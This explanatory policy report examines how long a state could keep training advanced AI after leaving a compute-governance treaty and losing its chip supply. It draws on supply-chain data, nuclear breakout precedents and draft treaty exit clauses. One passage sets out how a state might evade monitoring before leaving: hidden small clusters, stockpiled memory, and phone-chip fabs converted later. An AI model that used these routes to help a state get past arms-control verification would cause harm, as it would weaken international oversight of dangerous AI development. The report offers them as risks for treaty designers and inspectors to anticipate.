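# How long a state could keep training advanced AI after leaving a treaty and losing its chip supply

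## What an AI sprint needs from abroad and what a cutoff would stop

Training the most capable AI systems takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which hardly any country can make by itself. This dependence is why proposals to limit AI development by international agreement often focus on computing power, or "compute". Officials can count chips and stop shipments, which they cannot do with ideas. A member could still leave such an agreement, which is the usual weakness of arms control.

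Suppose a state leaves the treaty and begins a breakout sprint, an all-out effort to pass the treaty's limits and gain a lead. The states that stay in (the coalition) respond with a cutoff, ending sales, servicing and remote access for AI chips, memory, chipmaking machines and cloud services. The withdrawing state keeps the chips it already has. How long can it keep training better models with them, and when do its gains stall, meaning that the next fixed gain in capability takes longer than a stated limit, such as a year?

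No such treaty is in force as of December 2026. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls the infrastructure behind large training runs "largely unregulated" and presents its pause mechanism as a design that still lacked political will and some working hardware. Governments have experience with partial cutoffs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Those controls are an imperfect guide to a cutoff after a treaty exit, because they have loosened and tightened several times and China never signed such a treaty.

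### The supply chain, from design to rental

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Production starts with a design, and Nvidia's designs accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's count. Huawei, which has to use a separate manufacturing chain, made roughly 6 percent of the chips sold in 2025.

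Chip designers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software, most of it sold by three firms: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and a division of Germany's Siemens. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Lifts Export Curbs on EDA Software to China* (2025) gives their 2024 market shares as 31, 30 and 13 percent. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share at over 85 percent, counting a firm that Synopsys has since acquired. Chinese vendors lag behind, most of all in tools for the newest type of transistor.

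The factory then needs machines, above all for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can come close only by using repeated exposures, which add steps and lower the share of working chips. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the Dutch company is the only maker of EUV machines, and its main competitors in DUV are Canon and Nikon of Japan. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that ASML shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 of the most advanced DUV type that year, and that its share of all lithography was about 83 percent. Factories also buy machines that deposit, etch and inspect each layer, mostly from a handful of American and Japanese firms.

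Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, use those machines to turn silicon wafers into processors. Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives South Korea's Samsung 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. These shares include simple chips for cars and appliances, so they understate how much AI depends on TSMC. For the advanced manufacturing processes used to make AI accelerators, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90 percent.

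AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's supply. HBM also has the least spare capacity of any part of the chip supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three companies as effectively sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027, and finds that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD took nearly all the available supply in the second half of 2025. By the end of that year, memory made up about two-thirds of an accelerator's component costs. A state that lost access to these three sellers would have trouble finding HBM elsewhere at any price.

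TSMC also dominates the next step, advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory on one base with dense wiring. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the same four American designers take 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. Another of its estimates, for 2025, puts their share at over 90 percent.

More firms can do the steps that follow packaging. Accelerators go into servers together with ordinary processors, network switches, storage, and cooling and power equipment. Epoch AI's chip costs exclude this other equipment. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble many of these servers, but other firms, including Chinese ones, can also do this. Data centres depend even less on foreign suppliers. The owner needs land, a building and electricity. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 chips draw about 100 megawatts before cooling.

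Finally, a state with few chips of its own can rent them by the hour over the internet, chiefly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which gives a rough idea of who controls that supply.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argued that verifiers should track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. The same narrowness would make a cutoff effective, provided the coalition includes the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States, since each holds a link that the others cannot quickly replace. If the United States left the treaty, it would keep most of the world's installed compute and two of the three main design-software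 firms, but it would lose Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese wafers.

### Three uses of the same chips

How much training a state can do depends on how many chips it has and how those chips are divided among training, experiments and inference. Researchers use experiments to test ideas at a smaller scale before they commit to a large run. Inference means running a finished model each time someone uses it. The same accelerators can do all three jobs, and their owner decides the split.

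A simple product gives the size of a training run:

C = N × p × u × s × t

Here C is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip, u the fraction of that peak achieved in practice, s the share of the fleet given to the run, and t the run's length in seconds. As an illustration, suppose a state has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of peak for 100 days. (The H100 serves as the common unit of compute, the H100-equivalent.) The run comes to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP if it uses a quarter of the fleet, and 2.6 × 10^26 if it uses three-quarters. A cutoff would not prevent this tripling, because it needs no new hardware.

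A treaty might close off this option in advance. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the data that can flow between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can still serve text to users but cannot join a large training run. They also list inference-only chips among the technologies that still need to be developed. Until such measures exist, a state could switch data centres that serve customers to training.

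Switching all compute to training would slow research. Fewer experiments would mean slower gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a given capability takes, and a state with a fixed fleet of chips needs those gains most. Cutting inference would do commercial harm and also slow research, because AI models now do part of the research and programming that goes into their successors. A fixed fleet could also fall behind faster at running AI agents than in raw compute. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, using a measure of inference that includes memory and the links between chips.

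### Breakout time, from uranium to AI

Nuclear negotiators measure this kind of race by breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb, usually taken as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) puts Iran's breakout time at two to three months before an interim deal in 2013. The full agreement of 2015 lengthened it to about twelve months. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at 3.67 percent enrichment and could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. Together, those limits guaranteed a breakout time of at least a year for the first decade, which gave other governments time to react.

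The guarantee did not outlast the deal, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) describes as effectively no longer in force. According to the report, the United States pulled out in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by March 2022 an American official put the figure at as little as one week.

Brundage applies the idea of breakout time to AI in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, and a proposal of September 2026, timed for a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, bases a pause on it. For AI, breakout time runs from a state's decision to break out until it reaches a defined dangerous capability. The proposal names two such capabilities, AI that improves itself without human help and AI that can carry out a biological attack. It would keep all developers far enough from both that a skilled,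 well-funded team would need two to three years to reach either one. Its author chose this margin to be confident of one real year, expecting forecasts of AI progress to be badly off. The limits on chips and models can be traded against each other, so a pause that permits a stronger model and N chips per holder might have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and 2N chips.

The author also guessed that full self-improvement was one to two years away at the current pace. If so, reaching the target would probably mean deleting some of the strongest existing models. These figures are one person's judgement and aren't based on calculations like those used for centrifuges.

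Chips differ from uranium in ways that matter for a cutoff. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a training run uses only electricity and time and leaves the chips free for the next run, so cutting off supply does not by itself stop training. The starting points also differ. Iran had no bomb, and inspectors were measuring its stock of uranium. An AI agreement would begin with some 20 million accelerators already sold by late 2025, on Epoch AI's count, and nobody monitors most of them closely. Brundage expects even the hundred largest data centres to be much harder to track.

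A better AI model can also speed up work on the next one, whereas enriching one kilogram of uranium doesn't speed up enriching the next. The September proposal relies heavily on this contrast, perhaps too heavily, because enrichment also gives a head start. According to the Arms Control Association, getting uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. A state allowed to keep a model just under the danger line would have a similar head start.

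Iran is a better guide to what a state learns. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials thought a return to the deal would no longer have restored the full year, because Iranian engineers had by then gained experience with more advanced centrifuges. Similarly, coalition governments could not take back what a withdrawing state's researchers know about training, even if they cut off its cloud accounts. The one-year estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared sites, although American officials thought secret ones more likely. An AI estimate that counted only declared data centres would be too long for the same reason.

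A cutoff succeeds if it stalls the withdrawing state's AI training before the state reaches a dangerous capability. If the state needs eight months to reach that capability and the cutoff would take two years to stall training, the cutoff punishes the state but doesn't stop it.

### The four speeds of a cutoff

A cutoff would end rented services at once. A cloud provider can close an account the same day, so an importer (a state that buys or rents all its accelerators from abroad) that relies mainly on rental may be unable to start a sprint. Access to chip design software can also end quickly. In late May 2025 the US government told the three big vendors to stop selling to China without a licence, and TrendForce reported that Siemens blocked access to its technical sites there within days. The government lifted the restriction in early July, and Synopsys expected to restore full service in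 three business days. The five-week restriction was too short to show how a lasting loss would affect Chinese chip design. Even without the software, a factory can keep making chips from designs it already has.

Chips in the state's own buildings would keep working after a cutoff, but over months they would become harder to repair. Accelerators, switches and power supplies fail, and without new replacements the operator would have to use spares or strip parts from other machines. The exception would be if the treaty had required chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. Al Ramiah and colleagues include such offline licensing in their design, but concede that mechanisms that alter the hardware are the least ready.

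The fleet stops growing when deliveries run out. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make an accelerator's processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment. New chips could therefore keep arriving for about four months if the coalition let existing orders go through, but only chips already on their way would arrive if it seized unfinished goods. If a domestic chipmaking state, one that can make at least some accelerators on its own territory, imports its memory, its last chips leave the factory about two months after it packages the last imported memory stack. Losing new chips is a large loss by recent standards, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

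Chip factories decline most slowly, over months or years. About 95 percent of the lithography machines that ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, but they need constant maintenance. ASML earned €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in 2025 sales from servicing and upgrading customers' existing machines (ASML 2026). Factories differ in how much of that work their own engineers could take over.

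A new production line starts selling chips more than a year after its lithography machine is delivered, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Equipment that arrives shortly before the exit could therefore still add to the state's output a year into the cutoff. How much arrives depends partly on how much notice the state has to give before leaving.

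## Withdrawal terms, notice periods and stockpiling before exit

A treaty's exit clause determines how much warning the coalition gets and which chips the withdrawing state may lawfully keep. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and coordinate inspections.

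### Twelve months' notice and no chips left

Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must help the other members certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. It must either transfer every sizeable chip cluster and its advanced chipmaking machines to Council-approved custody abroad or make them permanently unusable under supervision. After that, it has no right to any AI infrastructure. If credible evidence shows that it is still working towards superintelligence, members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

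A state that obeyed all these terms would have almost no chips available for a rapid training effort after it left. It could keep unmonitored chips in sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents, because the draft requires monitoring only above that size. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's ceiling for a single training run. They also think that if the world scrapped its AI chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to build what a superintelligence project requires. A state that had complied until it left, and then lost its chip supply, would be in roughly that position.

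But the article sets no timetable within the year, so a state could run its whole fleet until the last few weeks and then refuse to give it up. If the United States or China withdraws, it also has a seat on the Council that must approve where its chips go. The draft also omits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requirement that a withdrawing state say which extraordinary events it is citing. Bunn and Timerbaev read the NPT's wording as allowing the UN Security Council and the other members to judge whether those reasons are adequate.

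Scher and colleagues suggest two stronger measures that they kept out of the text: chips that other members could switch off, and moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. Under the second measure, the owner would use its chips over the internet, and a cutoff would end that access within a day. This might be tolerable for an importer with a few data centres, but the United States would have to move much of the world's AI compute abroad and trust the hosts not to seize it in an unrelated quarrel. A host could also leave the treaty with the chips already on its soil.

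### Four months, from the time it takes to build a data centre

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. MIRI's long notice period protects the members who stay. Finke is more concerned with a member that has good reason to leave because a state outside the treaty is catching up.

In Finke's scenario, an outsider that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be able to free themselves from the limit in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, while the fastest completed frontier facility took about four months, and Finke uses the shorter figure. The 12-month figure would have given the same notice period as MIRI's, so the disagreement between the two proposals depends partly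 on which data centre the outsider is building.

Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers had analysed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice, and the Paris climate agreement requires one year's.

The recommendation assumes that members cannot halt each other's AI development, so a member complies mainly to protect its reputation. Finke expects a member that feels trapped to break the agreement, and nothing physical would prevent it. The recommendation also assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or foresee a build-up of chips outside the treaty, but a coalition that controlled chip supplies as tightly as a cutoff requires might well be able to prevent one. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if there were no outside rival, so the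 case for four months weakens as the coalition's control over chip supplies increases.

Notice gives the coalition a warning, but Finke does not ask the departing state to give up any hardware, and the state could even add more before it leaves. Chips already in production keep arriving for about four months, so nearly all of them could be delivered before the exit takes effect, unless suppliers stop on the day they receive the notice. A year's notice would also leave time for new orders. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body must approve each transfer of chips, so it could start refusing them at once, but the draft's normal rule favours the buyer.

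### Easy sales for chips, hard sales for machines

Under Article VI, chip sales between members have a presumption of approval. Each sale of a chipmaking machine to a member instead needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which must first weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the machine or leave the agreement. Sales of either kind to non-members have a presumption of denial.

The difference arises because an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, whereas a factory can produce chips for many. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a country that joins the treaty, builds up a supply chain and then withdraws.

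This reasoning is sound for a long contest but much weaker for a short one. Suppose one state leaves with 100,000 extra chips, and another leaves with a working factory that makes 50,000 a year. Ignoring wear, the first state gains 100,000 chip-years of computing in the first year, where a chip-year is one chip running for one year. The second gains only 25,000, because its chips arrive gradually. After two years the totals are 200,000 and 100,000, and they don't become equal until the end of the fourth year.

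| Years after exit | 100,000 chips in stock | Factory making 50,000 chips a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100,000 chip-years | 25,000 chip-years |
| 2 | 200,000 chip-years | 100,000 chip-years |
| 4 | 400,000 chip-years | 400,000 chip-years |

The crossing point would come sooner if chips wore out and later if the factory ran short of foreign parts or memory. In either case, the draft's rules are loosest for the purchase that helps most in the first two years, when a sprint is most likely to succeed.

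The drafters seem to have noticed part of this problem. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has the same 12-month notice and the same duty to remove chips, but no limit on chip production. The November 2025 text lets the Council cap annual output at a level that replaces ageing chips and permits modest growth, expressly to prevent stockpiling before an exit. But the cap is optional and applies to total production, so one member could still build up a stockpile by buying a larger share.

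### How a state might prepare to leave

The simplest way for a state to prepare for exit is to buy chips early, because the draft doesn't limit how many a member may hold in monitored sites. Members would report each planned transfer 14 days ahead and update a register of their clusters every 90 days, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Inspectors would therefore know quite accurately how many chips a state had. They would have more trouble knowing what the chips were for, because a state stockpiling them to train AI quickly after exit looks much like one whose citizens use a lot of AI. The best sign of stockpiling might be that the number of chips grows faster than the services running on them.

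Spare parts would be harder to collect. Broken chips count as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, and owners may not salvage components without permission. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be a loophole for a state that makes its own chips. The draft calls for monitoring HBM production, but its rules on sales mention only chips and chipmaking machines. Unless an annex covered memory separately, such a state could perhaps import far more HBM than it needed and package it with its own chips after leaving.

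The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP limits what a member can train but does little to shrink the fleet it could use in a sprint. The previous section's example fleet of 100,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, would pass that ceiling in about seven hours. The ceiling does affect which models the state has at the start. It could not have trained large new models as a member, but it would still have old ones. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Members could keep using these models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

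A state might also hide chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding sites below 100 could be quite difficult. At 40 percent of peak, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, enough to break the rule at a site inspectors might miss. Reaching 10^26 would take almost eight years, so the cluster would be useful for research during the treaty years but too slow for a large training run after exit. A state could instead spread its chips over many sites of 16 or fewer and bring them together on the day it leaves, though it would need at least 625 such sites to assemble 10,000 chips. The draft forbids members from splitting up clusters to evade monitoring, and calls for them to watch chip sales for signs of it.

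Building chip factories while still a member takes longer and is easier to detect. Inspectors would track AI chips from fabrication to the assembled server, and the Technical Body would halt any production it could not monitor. The draft also restricts research into better chipmaking, so a state that failed to get foreign chipmaking equipment could not freely develop its own.

A phone-chip factory would probably be the best disguise for a state preparing to make AI chips after it leaves. The draft treaty leaves trade between members in equipment for non-AI chips unrestricted, yet Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the same processes produce both phone and AI chips. If the annexes defined AI-chip equipment by its current use, a state could buy lithography tools for phone chips and switch the plant to AI chips after leaving. Inspectors should look for large purchases of HBM or of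 packaging lines to attach it, since phone chips don't need them.

Once it is ready, the state can give notice or leave without it. If it gives notice and complies, inspectors will check the chips' serial numbers against the register as they leave the country. Delays and missing chips would suggest that the state intends to cheat, and the coalition would have months to prepare. If the state leaves without notice, inspectors will find that they can no longer enter its facilities.

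The coalition would learn of a sudden exit almost at once, because the draft keeps large sites under continuous monitoring. The draft allows members to act quickly in an emergency, but its ordinary dispute procedure could be too slow. Under that procedure, a member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In those five days the same 100,000 H100s could do about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training, if the engineers had the code, data and network ready. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

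### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea (officially the DPRK) is the only state to have withdrawn from the NPT, and many other members do not recognise the withdrawal. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it that June, shortly before it would have taken effect. On 22 December 2002, it began cutting seals and disabling cameras at its reactor site, and five days later it ordered out the inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that the government announced its immediate withdrawal on 10 January 2003, 19 days after it began cutting the seals.

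Penalties against North Korea took far longer. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, and in April the Council expressed "concern". It imposed sanctions on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea reported its first nuclear test and three years and nine months after the exit. The Council also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, according to UN News' *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test*. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences did not stop the weapons programme. Penalties this slow would come too late even under the September 2026 pause proposal, which has a margin of two to three years.

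Part of the delay came from disagreement over sanctions. Kerr reports that South Korea's president argued against imposing them or isolating the North, and that an American spokesman said Washington would not necessarily seek them. The main cut in supplies came before North Korea left the treaty, when a US-led consortium suspended heating oil deliveries in November 2002. North Korea cited the suspension when it restarted its reactor. Cutting off chips early could likewise push a wavering member to leave.

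North Korea also had spent reactor fuel that the CIA thought contained enough plutonium for several weapons, so the country could make progress without importing more. A state with a large stock of AI chips would have the same advantage and could begin using them within days.

The United States, Russia, China and more than 30 other countries later tried to close this gap in *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a working paper for the NPT Review Conference. They recommended a final inventory of a leaver's nuclear material. They also proposed that suppliers develop ways to make a leaver return or dismantle what they had sold it, and that members consider refusing it further supplies. No public statement by the leaver could shorten the three-month notice period. Article XV of the MIRI draft goes further by also covering equipment that the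 leaver made itself. Iranian members of parliament were debating an exit from the NPT in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

### Would harsh terms keep states out?

Article XV may deter a government from joining, because its chips would be under foreign inspection while it was a member and it would lose them altogether if it left. Finke argues that states are likely to prefer agreements with a plausible way out, since their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly.

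MIRI's main reply to the broader worry about states that stay outside is that they would be worse off than members. The coalition would deny them chips and chipmaking machines, might ban imports of their AI services, and could sabotage prohibited projects. Their existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of their monitoring costs paid by richer ones. MIRI defends the strict terms for states that leave by arguing that the coalition would probably include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware, so a state that left could be unusually dangerous.

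That is a good explanation of why an importer would accept the terms, since it would lose its chip supply by staying out and has little hardware to forfeit by leaving. It explains less well why the United States or China would accept them, because MIRI relies on those two to provide the rewards and penalties for everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect fear of superintelligence to persuade both governments, but admit that neither was worried enough as of mid-2025.

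Harsh terms also give a state that has already joined a reason to skip the notice. It is certain to lose its chips if it follows Article XV, but if it expels the inspectors it keeps them unless someone seizes or destroys them, and it faces sanctions or attack only if the coalition can agree to act. Under Finke's terms a state loses less by leaving in an orderly way, so it might be more willing to give notice, but the coalition would then face a rival that still has all its chips. In both cases a state that intends to sprint will probably still have most of its chips when the cutoff begins.

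## Counting the computing power left on the day of the cutoff

A state that keeps its chips when it leaves the treaty will still have less computing power than most published figures suggest. Its AI companies may rent chips abroad, and the coalition will close those accounts on the first day. Some of the chips on its own soil may belong to foreign companies, which will try to lock it out. An estimate of what remains takes five steps:

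1. Count the accelerators on the state's territory.
2. Subtract those that foreign owners or suppliers could disable or withhold.
3. Add back the foreign-owned ones that the state could seize and get working.
4. Leave out everything that the state's companies rent abroad.
5. Decide what share of the remaining chips can move from serving users to training.

An imaginary importer has 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) on its territory, including 300,000 owned by foreign cloud companies. Its own companies rent another 150,000 abroad. After leaving the treaty, the importer seizes the foreign-owned data centres, gets two-thirds of their chips working, and assigns 60 percent of the whole fleet to training.

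| Step | Change | Chips left (H100e) |
|---|---:|---:|
| On the territory | | 500,000 |
| Foreign-owned | −300,000 | 200,000 |
| Seized and working | +200,000 | 400,000 |
| Rented abroad (150,000) | not counted | 400,000 |
| Assigned to training | 60 percent | 240,000 |

This country has 240,000 chips for its training run, though a newspaper might report that it has 650,000. If the seizure failed completely, the country would have 120,000.

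### Location, ownership and use

The count depends on where each chip is, who owns it and who uses it. The chip, its owner and its user are often in different countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. If China left the treaty, these companies would lose the use of the chips in Malaysia as soon as Malaysia or Megaspeed closed their accounts. If Malaysia left, it might seize the chips.

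A data centre's owner and user can also be different companies in the same country. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100e, but agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The owner, the user and the site are all American, so the rental does not change how much compute the United States would keep after leaving the treaty.

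*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found similar mismatches in the wider supply chain. It links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov think neither a headquarters nor a site is enough to show that a government has control. For a cutoff, though, location is the better starting point, because a government can send police to a building on its own soil.

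### How many chips each country has

The import data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* are a good public guide to where chips are located. They combine customs records with figures for domestic production. The shares quoted in the first section, 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China, come from an October 2026 update, and China's share includes the chips it makes itself. But customs records can be badly wrong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

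The table converts these shares into numbers of chips by applying them to the 20 million or so H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Not all of those were running by then, because owners need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

| Place | Rough stock at the end of 2025 (H100e) |
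|---|---:|
| United States | 14.4 million |
| China | 2 million |
| All other countries together | 3.6 million |

These numbers are already out of date. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. A year-old count could therefore be only a third of the true figure. That error is larger than the uncertainty in the count itself, since most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it.

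Measuring in H100e also adds some error, because Epoch AI calculates it from each chip's peak speed on paper with 8-bit numbers, and chips differ in how close they get to that peak. Epoch AI counts only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which probably matters most for China, since it has several smaller chip designers. The count also makes no explicit deduction for retired chips.

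The American share is similar when measured by ownership. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It divided chip sales among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres. Google held the most, with about 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from Google's own TPU chips, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

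The 71 percent and the 72 percent refer to different sets of chips. The five companies have data centres abroad, and the United States also hosts chips that belong to SpaceX, CoreWeave and others. If the United States left the treaty, it would keep the chips on its territory, but its companies could lose those in coalition countries.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, which is half of what the import data suggest. Epoch AI left smuggled chips out of this ownership figure, and they probably explain much of the gap, since its median estimate for them is 660,000 H100e. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data from lists of known large data centres as a lower bound for China, because the lists are incomplete and China discloses little.

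China may also have a large reserve of uninstalled chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips could add about 30 percent to a stock equivalent to 2 million H100s. The Chinese government had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. After leaving a treaty, it could approve them in a day, but building the chips into working clusters would take weeks or months.

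The 3.6 million H100e outside the United States and China are spread over many countries. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI put at about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025. South Korea's memory makers would make it a powerful member of a coalition, but it has no major publicly known AI site in operation, so it would have little computing power to keep training on its own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of large sites, describes Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom as playing only "marginal roles".

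For India and the Gulf states, data on electricity give only a loose ceiling. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expected data centres of all kinds to have the following capacity at the end of 2026:

| Region | Data-centre capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---:|
| United States | 56 |
| China | over 24 |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific, including India, Japan and South Korea | about 15 |
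| Europe, the Middle East and Africa | about 14 |
| Latin America | about 2 |

China has more than a fifth of this capacity but only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so capacity is a poor substitute for counting chips. The capacity figures are also uncertain, since published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

The Gulf's stock of compute could grow quickly. The United States eased exports of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates on 10 July 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find that large data-centre projects move fastest in the Emirates and the United States. A Gulf state that planned to leave a treaty could therefore add a lot of compute shortly before leaving, as long as its suppliers didn't suspect the plan.

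### Seizing foreign-owned data centres

For an importer, the largest uncertainty may be whether it could use the foreign-owned chips on its soil. The nearest precedents come from other industries. In March 2022, after Western sanctions forced foreign companies to cancel their aircraft leases with Russian airlines, Russia passed a law that let the airlines keep the planes. The owners lost access to some 400 aircraft that were still in Russia.

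A data centre is harder to take over than a plane because its owner can act from another continent, locking out every local user within minutes and erasing the encryption keys needed to read stored data. The state would get the chips and the building but perhaps not the software that ran them. Its engineers would have to take control of the power and cooling systems, wipe the servers, install new software and get the network running again. Local staff who knew the site would make this much faster.

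The type of chip also matters. Engineers worldwide know how to run standard Nvidia servers. Google designed its TPUs, and Amazon its Trainium chips, largely for their own data centres and software. Far fewer outsiders have run a large cluster of either. A state that seized a TPU site might need months to get it working well, and could fail.

If the state gives four months' notice, as Finke recommends, or the 12 months in the MIRI draft, a foreign company that owns chips there could shut down its sites and ship the chips home. The state could stop them at the border, but that would reveal its plans before it had formally left. If the state left without notice, the owner would have time to lock the system but not to move the hardware.

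Given so little evidence, an analyst should probably work out the result for three cases, in which a seizure recovers none of the foreign-owned chips, half of them or nearly all of them. The choice of case would hardly change the total for the United States, because American companies own most of the chips there. For a country that relies on foreign cloud companies, it could determine whether a sprint is possible at all.

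### Losing cloud accounts, hosted models and software support

When a cloud provider closes an account, the customer loses both computing power and access to any code, training data and models that it stored only there. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns a large stake, days after the European Union sanctioned the company. Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data and went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month. A provider can therefore act within days, even against a company in a country that has not joined the sanctions. A state preparing to leave a treaty would copy everything important to its own servers first.

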